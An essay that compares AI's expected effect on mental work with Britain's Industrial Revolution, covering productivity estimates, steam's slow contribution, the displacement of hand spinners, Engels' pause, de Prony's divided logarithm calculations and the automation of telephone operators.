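# AI and cognitive labour compared with industrialisation, and what would shorten the gap between discovery and application

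## What does it mean to reorganise cognitive labour, and what is being compared?

The Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, moved much of the work of spinning, weaving, lifting and hauling from human and animal muscle to machines. Many people now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do something similar to mental work. They mostly have in mind large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and other data and can then write, calculate, produce software and operate other programs. Heads of AI companies and a good number of economists have publicly said that the change could be larger and much faster than industrialisation. Some of them also expect new discoveries to reach hospitals, factories and households sooner than they do today.

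Cognitive labour is the work of handling information, reasoning and deciding, whether people or AI systems do it. It happens outside offices too, and most jobs combine it with manual labour. A nurse, for example, does cognitive labour when working out a dose and manual labour when giving the injection.

### Faster tasks, automated tasks and reorganised work

In a hypothetical insurance office, a clerk reads each claim, checks it against the policy, proposes a payment and drafts a letter for a supervisor to sign. A claim takes an hour of work but two weeks to get through the office, because it spends most of that time waiting in somebody's tray. A writing tool that halves the ten minutes spent on the letter speeds up one task, but the claim still takes fifty-five minutes of work and the customer still waits two weeks. Software that checks the policy by itself takes over a task. The clerk has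 less to do, but the steps come in the same order and claims still wait between them. The office reorganises only when it changes who does what, and when. It might let software settle simple claims while the customer is on the phone, give the clerks the disputed ones and have the supervisor review a sample afterwards, which could eliminate the two-week wait.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) calls this kind of change the "rebundling of work", in which tasks move to machines and jobs form again around what people still do, such as judgment, oversight and fitting systems together.

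How workers fare depends on which tasks are left to combine into jobs. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recalled an argument that Fortune (2026) credited to the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok. If machines do 90 percent of a job, people move to the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their day, and each person gets about ten times as much done. This assumes that the machines' share takes almost no human time and that customers buy the extra output. If customers want only twice as much as before, a fifth of the workers can supply it.

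The last 10 percent may not stay with people. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, set out two broad scenarios. In one, employers keep paying for human expertise, but the kind they want changes quickly, so the main difficulty is moving from old work to new. In the other, machines provide better and cheaper expertise, human expertise loses its economic value, and the labour market no longer spreads income widely. Cognitive labour is reorganised in both scenarios, but most people keep a place in it only in the first.

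### The scale claim and the lag claim

The comparison with industrialisation involves two claims. The scale claim is that AI could change economic output as much as machines did, or more. The lag claim is that the time between discovery and application will shorten. People often make these claims together, but either could be true without the other.

Suppose AI takes over most accounting, legal drafting and customer service, using methods that already exist. Output could rise enormously even if a new drug still took ten years to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy. Now suppose instead that drug companies cut those ten years to three, and nothing else changes, in an economy where drugs make up 2 percent of output. Even if the industry doubled in size, the economy would grow by a one-time 2 percent, though this figure misses much of the benefit to patients. Something like the second case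 has happened. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 went from design to approval within a year, but they are not regarded as the start of a new industrial revolution.

The number of discoveries per year is separate from the lag between discovery and application, though the two are easy to confuse. If researchers make ten times as many discoveries but each takes as long as before to be applied, the lag is unchanged. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* treats the two separately. He guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, and so deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. But he also expects an "unavoidable constant delay", because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. For a drug that works really well, he puts the delay at about a year from end to end. He has more confidence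 in AI's ability to invent fundamental technologies than in its ability to address inequality and economic growth, where human constraints matter more. So one of the best-known optimists is more confident in something close to the lag claim than in the scale claim.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Measuring a lag requires a defined start and end. Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, uses the economist Joseph Schumpeter's three stages of technological development, with nuclear power as an example. Invention is the first demonstration that something can work. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed that people could start and control a nuclear chain reaction. Innovation is the first practical or commercial use, which Grubler dates to 1958, sixteen years later, when the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began generating commercial electricity. Diffusion is the spread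 among users. By the time Grubler wrote, the United States had more than one hundred reactors, which produced about 20 percent of its electricity.

The lag between discovery and application depends a good deal on what counts as application. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The first atomic bomb test followed six and a half years later, in July 1945. Commercial nuclear power took about nineteen years, and nuclear power took roughly half a century to supply a fifth of American electricity. Someone could therefore use this one case to argue either that science reaches use quickly or that it does so slowly.

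The stages also matter for the claim about scale, because an economy changes through diffusion. Grubler opens with the spread of Cistercian monasteries and their farming methods, and writes, "One abbey could not transform European agriculture; 740 did." He counts knowledge, skills and ways of organising as part of technology, so these have to spread along with the machines. For the insurance office, buying the software is easier than learning the skills and reorganising the work to use it.

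### What the numbers mean

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because they have uses across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks AI is probably another. That supports comparing AI with these technologies, but it doesn't show how large AI's effect will be, since a technology can have uses everywhere and still add only a little in each place.

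The usual measure of technological progress is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists work out its growth as a remainder:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of hours worked)

Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and hours by 1.5 percent, and capital receives a third of income. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for another, and the remaining point is TFP growth. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it includes the effects of better machines and better organisation, as well as measurement errors. If the insurance office settled twice as many claims with the same clerks and the same computers, its TFP would double, even if nobody had invented anything.

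Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. An economy growing at rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 70 years at 1 percent, 23 years at 3 percent and just under 5 years at 15 percent. A person would see the economy double about once in a lifetime at 1 percent growth, but three times by the age of fifteen at 15 percent, to eight times its original size.

### Who makes the comparison

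In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described the coming change as "10 times the impact the Industrial Revolution was, 10 times faster", over a decade instead of a century. He gave no unit for impact, and the growth rate this implies depends heavily on the unit. Suppose, for simplicity, that industrialisation doubled income in a century. Ten times that gain would leave income eleven times as high after a decade, which takes growth of about 27 percent a year. Ten times as many doublings would take growth of 100 percent a year. The remark is therefore more useful for conveying magnitude than as a forecast that anyone could check.

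Hassabis also made a version of the claim about the lag between discovery and application. He hopes that Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, will cut drug discovery from years to months. In the drug industry, "drug discovery" usually means the search for a molecule worth testing. Trials in patients come afterwards, so a faster search would remove only part of the wait.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, instead compare the pace of science and technology. They think advanced AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, an estimate based on how fast AI's contribution to research is growing. To convey the speed, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years, with people walking on the moon in mid-1929 and three months between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima.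 They expect mathematics and computational biology, which can advance through reasoning and simulation, to speed up more than particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. Even though they expect an intelligence explosion, they predict this difference between fields, which is a reason for caution about the lag claim.

The comparison with the most signatories is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised and released on 13 July. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed by then, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and the number was nearing 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). According to the statement, more powerful AI could transform the economy on a scale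 "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The signatories include OpenAI's chief financial officer, Google's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. As Silicon Canals pointed out, they signed in their own names rather than for their companies, and the statement uses "may" and "could" throughout and makes no forecast. We can therefore infer only that the signatories take the claim about scale seriously as a possibility. The statement doesn't address the lag between discovery and application.

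The powerful AI described in Amodei's 2024 essay would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, prove unsolved theorems, work alone for days or weeks, direct laboratory equipment and run as millions of copies. The models of late 2026 already fit part of that description, so this is only partly speculation. They work as agents, using other software to carry out long tasks with many steps, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved mathematical theorems that people had tried and failed to prove. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produces most of the code at major AI companies. The models have no bodies, though, so they can act in the physical world only through people, instruments or robots.

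John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, whose critical reply to the July statement Axios quoted, granted that AI might have big effects. He objected to policymakers steering it, and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Others have questioned how large the change will be. The research group MIT FutureTech, in *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), agreed on the direction of the promised leap in science but called itself "cautiously ambivalent" about its size. Makrehchi stresses that no earlier transition, including industrialisation, was a complete break, because institutions eventually caught up with each one. Hassabis complained at Stanford that the economists he meets are "pretty skeptical" and ask where AI shows up in output figures.

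Kishtainy cites two of the better-known sceptics. Robert Gordon argues that the world has used up the easiest large innovations. William Nordhaus tested whether economies show signs of approaching a singularity, a point at which machines improve themselves and growth keeps accelerating, and found most of the conditions far from met. Nordhaus ran those tests before the current models existed, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do now. Kishtainy's own objection holds up better. Much of the economy is physical, and to take it over, machines would have to cut hair and calm crying toddlers as well as reason.

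## What did industrialisation change, how fast, and who gained?

Economic historians now think the Industrial Revolution was slower than they once believed, which matters to anyone who expects AI to match it. In Charles Feinstein's 1981 estimates, growth in British total factor productivity (TFP) jumped from 0.2 percent a year before 1800 to 1.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley then reworked the output figures and found no such jump. The revised estimates in Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) show no TFP growth between 1760 and 1780, followed by growth of 0.3 percent a year from 1780 to 1831 and 0.75 percent a year from 1831 to 1873.

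Total output grew faster than that, because Britain was also adding workers and capital. It rose by 1.7 percent a year from 1780 to 1831 and by 2.4 percent a year from 1831 to 1873. Those rates are similar to growth in a rich country in a good year today, but over 93 years they made the economy more than six times as large.

Much of the extra output came from population growth, so output per worker is a better measure of productivity. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculates from the Crafts-Harley figures that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 (about 0.6 percent a year) and by another 90 percent between 1840 and 1900 (about 1.1 percent a year). The average worker in 1900 produced nearly 2.8 times as much as the average worker in 1780, although the rise in a typical decade was at most about a tenth.

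### When growth began

Nobody recorded the output of medieval England. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin*, therefore inferred productivity from wages and population, for which better records survive. The simplest version of their method uses one equation:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the amount of land, which is fixed, and L is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how much production depends on land. When more people work the same land, each additional worker adds less and wages fall. If the population grows and wages don't fall, productivity must have risen. The estimate of α comes from the Black Death of 1348, which killed roughly a third of the population and left the survivors with higher wages.

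In 1630 England had almost exactly the same wage and population as in 1300, so productivity cannot have changed much in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero until 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860 (with a plausible range of 3 to 8 percent). They assume that employers paid workers what an extra worker added to output, and admit that this is a strong assumption for the period. Still, their estimate for 1810 to 1860, about half a percent a year, is within the range of Crafts's figures, which come from quite different data.

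The 5 percent estimate depends on the treatment of land. Holding α constant gives productivity growth of 16 percent a decade in the nineteenth century. In the preferred version, α falls by about half between 1760 and 1860, from 0.54 to 0.29, because coal was replacing energy sources that took up land, such as firewood and fodder for horses. Coal supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and 92 percent in 1850, when total energy use was eleven times as large. On this account, much of the faster growth of the Industrial Revolution came from removing land as a bottleneck. Whether that counts as productivity growth is partly a question of definition, but people were better supplied with goods either way.

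### Why steam added so little before 1830

James Watt's improved steam engine, patented in 1769, usually gets much of the credit for industrialisation. Crafts measured its contribution to growth in output per worker by adding two effects.

The first effect comes from having more engines. Crafts multiplies the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the engines' share of national income. Between 1800 and 1830, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, but income from the engines was only 0.4 percent of national income, so they added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. The second effect comes from cheaper power. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use by 1910, users saved about £38 million a year, or 1.8 percent of national output. Over the forty years, this added 0.05 percentage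 points a year to growth. Crafts makes similar calculations for railways, which ran on steam from the start.

Steam's contribution to the growth of British output per worker, in percentage points a year (Crafts):

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
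| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The peak came 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so a mill owner with a good river had little reason to buy one. Steam caught up with water power only in 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital. A horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill as much in 1830 as it had in 1800. Costs then fell quickly once engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold high pressure, and by 1870 Britain had more than two million steam horsepower. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of it, and farming used hardly any.

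Crafts's method leaves out any effect steam had on productivity in related industries, and it can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam. The omission is probably small before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, and Manchester and Birmingham had already grown around canals. It may be larger after 1850, in which case steam's effect was bigger than Crafts estimated but came no earlier.

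This small contribution is in some tension with the large role that Bouscasse and colleagues give to coal and steam. The reason may be partly that coal mattered before the steam engine did. In 1800 coal already supplied nearly four-fifths of the country's energy, but all the steam engines in Britain together had 35,000 horsepower, so most of that coal must have gone into fires and furnaces.

### From the cottage to the factory

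Spinning, the twisting of loose fibres into yarn, changed earlier and more completely than almost any other work. Edward Baines described the old method in 1835, in a passage available as *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning* (2017). The spinner turned a wheel with one hand and drew out a roll of combed cotton with the other, while the spindle twisted it into a thick, loose thread. She then spun this thread again to make it fine. Each wheel made one thread at a time, and thousands of spinners working all day could not make enough yarn for the weavers.

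James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, invented in the mid-1760s, let one person spin eight threads at once, and later a hundred. It was cheap, hand-powered and small enough for a cottage. Like the writing tool in the insurance office, it made one task faster without changing how the work was organised. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, ran best on a water wheel, so workers had to leave home and come to the machine. In 1771 Arkwright set up a water-powered mill at Cromford in Derbyshire.

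A merchant supplied fibre to a woman spinning at home and paid her by the amount she spun. She could stop to look after a child or bring in the harvest. In a mill, one wheel turned the shafts that drove all the machines, so everyone had to start and stop together and keep pace with the shafts, and the owner set the hours. The owner had also invested in the building and machinery and lost money whenever they stood idle, which was a reason for very long days. An overseer could watch dozens of people at once, which a merchant could not do when spinners worked in cottages across a county. Different people minded the separate machines that carded the fibre, drew it into loose thread and spun it, and children tied the threads that broke.

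Some of the spinner's skill moved into the equipment. The encyclopedia article *Industrial Revolution* describes a similar shift in silk weaving, where looms with mechanical codes let a fairly unskilled weaver make complicated cloth. But factories also created new skills. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule, developed in 1779, combined features of the jenny and the water frame, and the men who ran these machines were among the best-paid industrial workers in the country.

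| How the yarn was spun | Hours of labour per pound of cotton yarn |
|---|---|
| By hand in India, eighteenth century | more than 500 |
| Crompton's first mule, 1779 | 20 |
| Mule with 100 spindles, 1798 | 10 |
| Water-powered mule, 1800 | 3 |
| Richard Roberts's self-acting mule, 1825 | about 1.4 |
| Machines of 1972 | 0.4 |

The starting figure is for Indian spinners using a hand-held spindle, so it probably exaggerates the gain over an Englishwoman's wheel. The later rows, which avoid that problem, show labour per pound falling by a factor of fifteen in the 46 years after the first mule. The machines also made better yarn. English hand-spun cotton was too weak for the lengthwise threads in cloth, so weavers had to use linen. The water frame made cotton thread strong enough, and the mule made thread as fine as India's best. Between the late 1780s and the mid-1820s, the price of very fine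 yarn fell by 93 percent after inflation. The price of finished cloth fell by only about three-quarters, partly because weaving was slower to mechanise.

### What happened to the spinners and weavers

Around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 percent of the population, spun by hand, according to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. Nearly all of them were women and children, and Schneider thinks spinning was probably the largest employment outside farming. An earlier version, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimated that up to a fifth of women and children spun. By 1851 the factory jobs that replaced hand spinning employed less than 1 percent of the population, and men and boys held more than half of them. About 7.5 percent of the population would therefore have had to find other work.

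Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared what observers had written about particular places. Around 1770 the travel writer Arthur Young found work for women widely available. In 1834 a government commission on poor relief asked parishes about women's work, and 1,563 replied. A third reported that women had little or irregular work, and another 14 percent reported none. Schneider also matched the parishes that appear in both surveys. Only one was short of work for women in the 1770s, but half were by the 1830s.

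Machinery is unlikely to explain every reported shortage of work. Local officials answering a commission on poor relief may have had reasons to stress how little work there was, and farming had its own troubles after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. But spinning had disappeared from all the matched parishes, and some of the officials named its loss without being asked. Many women had spun in the months when farms did not need them, so the loss often left them with too little work for part of the year, which a count of people with no job at all would miss.

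Hand-loom weavers gained from the mechanisation of spinning for about a generation. As mills produced more yarn, merchants needed more people to weave it. *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) describes a "golden age" that began with the growth of factory spinning in the 1780s. Then factories mechanised weaving too, and hand weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s. Kishtainy recounts Friedrich Engels's description of the remaining hand weavers in Manchester, who worked up to eighteen hours a day for very little pay.

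Mechanisation did not always throw people out of work. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that tracked the mechanisation of English bootmaking through more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Established bootmakers rarely lost their places, and the craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. A trade can decline painlessly like this if it shrinks no faster than its workers retire. Cotton spinning changed too fast for that, and its new jobs were often in other places and went to other people.

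### Why it began in Britain

Robert Allen's explanation starts from prices. British labour was expensive by international standards, while coal and, to a lesser extent, capital were cheap. The essay *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came* summarises the argument as one about demand for inventions, in which people adopted machines only where and when it was profitable. For example, a machine that cost £10 a year and saved 300 days of work would be worth buying at a wage of a shilling a day, when it would save £15, but not at sixpence a day, when it would save £7.50. Inventors would then have had good reason to develop such a machine in the high-wage country and little reason to do so elsewhere.

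Steam power supports the idea that prices guide invention. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, pioneered high-pressure engines that saved fuel. Cheap coal explains less about the first spinning mills, because they ran on water power.

The main criticism concerns wages. Allen's argument depends on labour having been expensive in spinning, the trade that mechanised first, so Humphries and Schneider studied hand spinners' pay. They found that spinning was badly paid and that wages had not risen much before the jenny and the water frame appeared. This is a serious problem for Allen's argument, but it may not refute it. Employers care about the cost of a pound of yarn, and yarn that takes many hours to spin can be expensive even when wages are low. Merchants also wanted cotton yarn that could compete with India's, which would have been a reason to build better machines whatever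 spinners earned.

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, puts more weight on the supply of ideas. In his account, Enlightenment Europe built up a large stock of "useful knowledge", meaning an understanding of how nature works and practical instructions for making things. Books, societies and personal contacts spread it between scholars and craftsmen. Britain also had unusually many skilled mechanics, who could turn a sketch into a working machine and then improve it. Although Allen and Mokyr disagree about what led to the key machines, Styles notes that both treat the jenny and the water frame as "macro-inventions", major breakthroughs that make many small improvements possible.

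Critics of Mokyr object that the early machines owed little to science. Hargreaves was a weaver and Arkwright had been a barber. Steam engineers were using high pressure decades before the theory of heat explained why it worked so well. The estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues also fit his argument poorly, because they show productivity growing from 1600, before the Enlightenment. The same dates are a problem for explanations that credit Britain's political settlement of 1688. Mokyr's argument is more convincing on why progress continued. High wages can explain why someone bought the first jenny, but it is harder to see how they alone could have sustained a century of improvements.

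### Engels' pause

Engels's *The Condition of the Working Class in England* argued in 1845 that factory owners were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen's figures largely support this for the years before he wrote. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. The pattern then reversed, and between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. By 1900 real wages were about 2.5 times their 1780 level, and output per worker was about 2.8 times its 1780 level.

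The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year and real wages did not grow. Most of the gain went to the owners of capital. Their share of national income rose from 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 percent in the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 percent to about half.

Allen explains both the lag in wages and their later rise through investment. New technology made capital more valuable, so profits rose. In his model, people save from profits and rents but not from wages, so the higher profits paid for more mills, machines and railways. Wages lagged while there was too little capital to use the technology fully. By the middle of the century investment had caught up, and wages began to rise with output.

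Bouscasse and colleagues blame population growth instead. The number of people in England more than tripled between 1740 and 1860, from 6 million to almost 20 million, and in their model more workers means lower wages. If they are right, the pause is a poor guide to AI, because rich countries no longer have population growth like that. Allen's explanation implies that something similar could happen whenever a new technology makes capital much more valuable. The two explanations could both be partly right, but crowding on the land should have enriched landlords above all, and Allen's finding that rents rose slowly and landlords' share of income fell counts against population as the whole explanation.

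Some historians doubt that there was much of a pause. Gregory Clark has argued that wages grew faster than Feinstein's index, which Allen uses, shows, and that output grew more slowly, so workers gained more than anyone else. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. The choice of series also affects estimates of profits, because Allen calculates profits as what remains of national income after wages and rents. Business records, which offer a partial check, indicate returns of 9 to 13 percent in the cotton industry around 1800, which fits Allen's estimate for the time, and returns on fixed capital of more than 20 percent in the wool trade in the 1850s.

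Clark's wage series for building labourers, which Bouscasse and colleagues use, stagnates in the eighteenth century and rises sharply after 1800, when Allen's is flat. The evidence that wages fell behind at some point is therefore stronger than the evidence on when they did. Wage figures also cover only people who had work. A family whose father earned slightly more in 1830 could still have been poorer than its grandparents if the women had lost their paid spinning work.

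### What to measure in a comparison

People who say AI will be "like the Industrial Revolution" could mean any of four quantities, and Britain's figures for them are very different in kind.

| Measure | Britain |
|---|---|
| Growth of output per worker | 0.6 percent a year in 1780–1840, 1.1 percent in 1840–1900 (Allen) |
| Duration | 80 to 100 years from Watt's patent to steam's peak contribution (Crafts) |
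| Share of people who had to find other work | about 7.5 percent of the population, from hand spinning alone, between about 1770 and 1851 (Schneider) |
| Real wages | up 12 percent in 1780–1840, up 123 percent in 1840–1900 (Allen) |

The growth rate is the easiest figure to misuse. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, model a future in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution and income per person grows by 4.1 percent a year in 2100. They call this consistent with historical industrial revolutions, but Britain's output per worker grew at less than a third of that rate in every period Allen measures between 1760 and 1900. Their scenario does resemble Britain's experience in that growth more than doubles, compared with a world without AI. For AI to produce the whole British gain of 1780 to 1900 in a tenth of the time, output per worker would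 have to grow by about 9 percent a year for twelve years.

Britain's industrialisation took most of a century if counted from Watt's patent, though cotton spinning was transformed within about fifty years of the first jenny. Electricity had its main effect on American growth about forty years after the first commercial power stations, so other technologies need not follow Britain's timetable.

Growth figures hardly show the share of people who had to find other work, so that measure is the most likely to be overlooked. In the United States today, 7.5 percent of the population would be about 25 million people. The British figure doesn't represent an equivalent number of full-time jobs, though, because most spinners had other work as well. In a separate survey of the research, Schneider argues that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent on the scale of the changes now in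 prospect.

The timing of wage gains matters as much as their eventual size. By Allen's figures, the average real wage rose 12 percent between 1780 and 1840, by which time someone who started work at fifteen in 1780 would have been seventy-five.

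## Has mental work been divided and mechanised before?

The French government had mental work organised like a factory while spinning mills were still new. In 1793 it asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for mathematical tables larger and more accurate than any before them. France was adopting the metric system and wanted to divide the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, so surveyors needed new tables of sines and tangents. De Prony also had to recalculate the logarithms of all whole numbers up to 200,000. The logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so anyone with a good table could replace a long multiplication with an addition.

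De Prony later said he had expected the work to take longer than his lifetime, until he opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop. In Smith's first chapter, ten people who divide the work make more than 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained person working alone might hardly make one. De Prony decided to produce logarithms the same way. Smith's influence is plausible, but Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, points out that the École Polytechnique, where de Prony claimed to have been teaching at the time, did not yet exist.

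### How the logarithm factory worked

A few leading mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. Seven or eight calculators who knew advanced mathematics used them to work out starting values, wrote these values on sheets and later checked the results. The largest group filled in the rest of each sheet by addition and subtraction. Its members were called computers, which then meant people who compute.

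The method works for any table whose entries change smoothly, such as a table of square numbers. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49 are 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, and each gap is 2 larger than the last. To find the next square without multiplying 8 by 8, a computer adds 2 to 13 to get 15, then adds 15 to 49 to get 64.

Logarithms need more preparation. The gap between the logarithm of n and that of n + 1 is

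gap = 0.4342944819… × (1/n − 1/(2n²) + 1/(3n³) − …)

A calculator put 10,000 into this formula and got 0.0000434272768627. A similar formula showed that the next gap would be smaller by 0.000000004342076382. The computer received these two numbers, along with the logarithm of 10,000, which is exactly 4, and continued as follows:

- log 10,001 = 4.00000000000000 + 0.00004342727686 = 4.00004342727686
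- next gap = 0.0000434272768627 − 0.0000000043420764 = 0.0000434229347863
- log 10,002 = 4.00004342727686 + 0.00004342293479 = 4.00008685021165

The amount by which the gaps shrink also changes slightly, so the real sheets had up to six columns of differences, each correcting the one before. Small rounding errors built up. After 200 numbers the calculators supplied a new exact value, which started the next run and showed how far the last one had drifted. In Roegel's (2011) modern reconstruction, in *Tables du cadastre*, the drift at 10,200 is 6 in the fourteenth decimal place, too small to affect the twelve decimals that de Prony meant to print. Two separate teams each did all the calculations so that they could check each other's results.

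De Prony put the number of computers at 60 to 80 in one account and 150 to 200 in another. The payrolls suggest there were never more than 20 or 25. Roegel supports the lower figure with a rough calculation. The tables contain about 400,000 results, each worked out twice. At 100 correct results per person per day, that comes to 8,000 days of work, which 16 people could do in 500 working days.

The computers finished in about three years, by the middle of 1796, but nobody printed the full tables. The government ran short of money and closed de Prony's office in 1799. A later plan to share the printing costs with Britain failed, probably because the British wanted angles in ordinary degrees. The French army's geographical service finally published a shortened version in 1891, 95 years after the computers finished. The tables seem to have been a white elephant, as a 2012 article called them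 in its title, *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*. Dividing the mental work made the calculation fast but didn't bring the results into use any sooner.

### Babbage and the price of skill

In *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the English mathematician Charles Babbage used de Prony's tables to argue that people could divide mental labour as successfully as manual labour. Smith had attributed the gains from dividing work to practice, the time saved in not changing tasks and the invention of machines. Babbage thought Smith had missed the most important reason, which was that an employer who splits a job into parts can pay for exactly the skill each part needs.

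He showed this with the wages of pin-makers. Ten people, working one after another, took about 7.7 hours to make a pound of pins, at a labour cost of just under 13 pence. The man who whitened the pins earned six shillings a day, but a pound of pins needed only about six minutes of his time. Fixing on the heads took four hours, and a woman did it for one shilling and threepence a day. If the whitener had made the whole pound himself at the same speed, his wages would have come to 46 pence, more than three and a half times as much.

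The same reasoning applies to the tables. Legendre could have added up the columns, but doing so would have wasted his time, and he might not have done it better. According to Babbage, nine-tenths of the computers knew only addition and subtraction, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

Babbage also saw division as a step towards machinery. A worker who does one simple operation all day is likely to think of a tool for it, and a machine combines such tools under a single source of power. He tried to build a calculating engine that worked by differences, but never completed it. He expected it to replace all of de Prony's computers and to give the mathematicians new work finding formulas that suited the machine.

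Some of the mental work that Babbage described changed a great deal without any machine. London banks had once sent clerks round to one another to collect the money due on cheques. By the time he wrote, about thirty clerks sat in one room in Lombard Street, each with an open box, while others walked past and dropped in the cheques. At four o'clock the clerks added up what their banks owed one another, and at five they paid only the differences. Babbage estimated that they settled an average of about £2.5 million a day using perhaps £200,000 in banknotes. This was a full reorganisation of the work, like that of the insurance office that settles claims over the phone, and it required little more than a shared room and fixed times.

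### Offices of human computers

Computing remained a job for people for more than a century after de Prony. In 1912 the astronomer Ernest Brown, whom Roegel quotes, wrote that scientists were handing large calculations to "professional computers" and wanted better tables and machines to save time and money "just as in business". Around the same time, a German project came close to what Babbage had planned. Three or four people spent a year preparing starting values by hand, and a purpose-built machine then added the differences and printed the results.

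The offices grew larger before they disappeared. In New York, a government relief project that began in 1938 employed several hundred people to make mathematical tables, and many of these workers did only one or two kinds of arithmetic. During the Second World War, the American army employed women with desk calculators to calculate the paths of artillery shells. One path took a person about 20 hours. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945, could calculate it in about 30 seconds. Six of the women became its first programmers. Electronic machines later took over the rest of the work, and "computer" came to mean the machine rather than the person.

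### What happened to telephone operators

Telephone operators are a better case for studying the effects on workers, because the American census recorded their occupation and cities automated on known dates. An operator answered a caller, asked for the number and plugged a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. The job combined manual and cognitive labour, and it became harder as the network grew. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers has almost 50 million possible pairs of callers. With mechanical switching, callers did part of the operator's work themselves by turning a dial to make the connection.

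In 1920, telephone operators made up about 2 percent of working women in the United States, and about 4 percent of working women who were young, white and American-born. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find out when each city switched to dialling. They focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, because these usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched.

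The economists compared young women in the same city before and after the change, and compared that trend with the trend in cities of similar size that had not yet changed. The comparison is convincing only if cities did not automate because of something else affecting women's jobs. Size mattered far more to when a city automated than anything else the economists measured, and the exact date was often close to arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not change over until March 1939.

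After a city changed over, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Many women did the job for only a year or two, so the loss may have closed off a first job to 10 to 15 percent of women in the most affected age groups. Yet the share of young women in work did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, or took lower-paid work in restaurants. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Wage records from the time are patchy, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages had dropped much.

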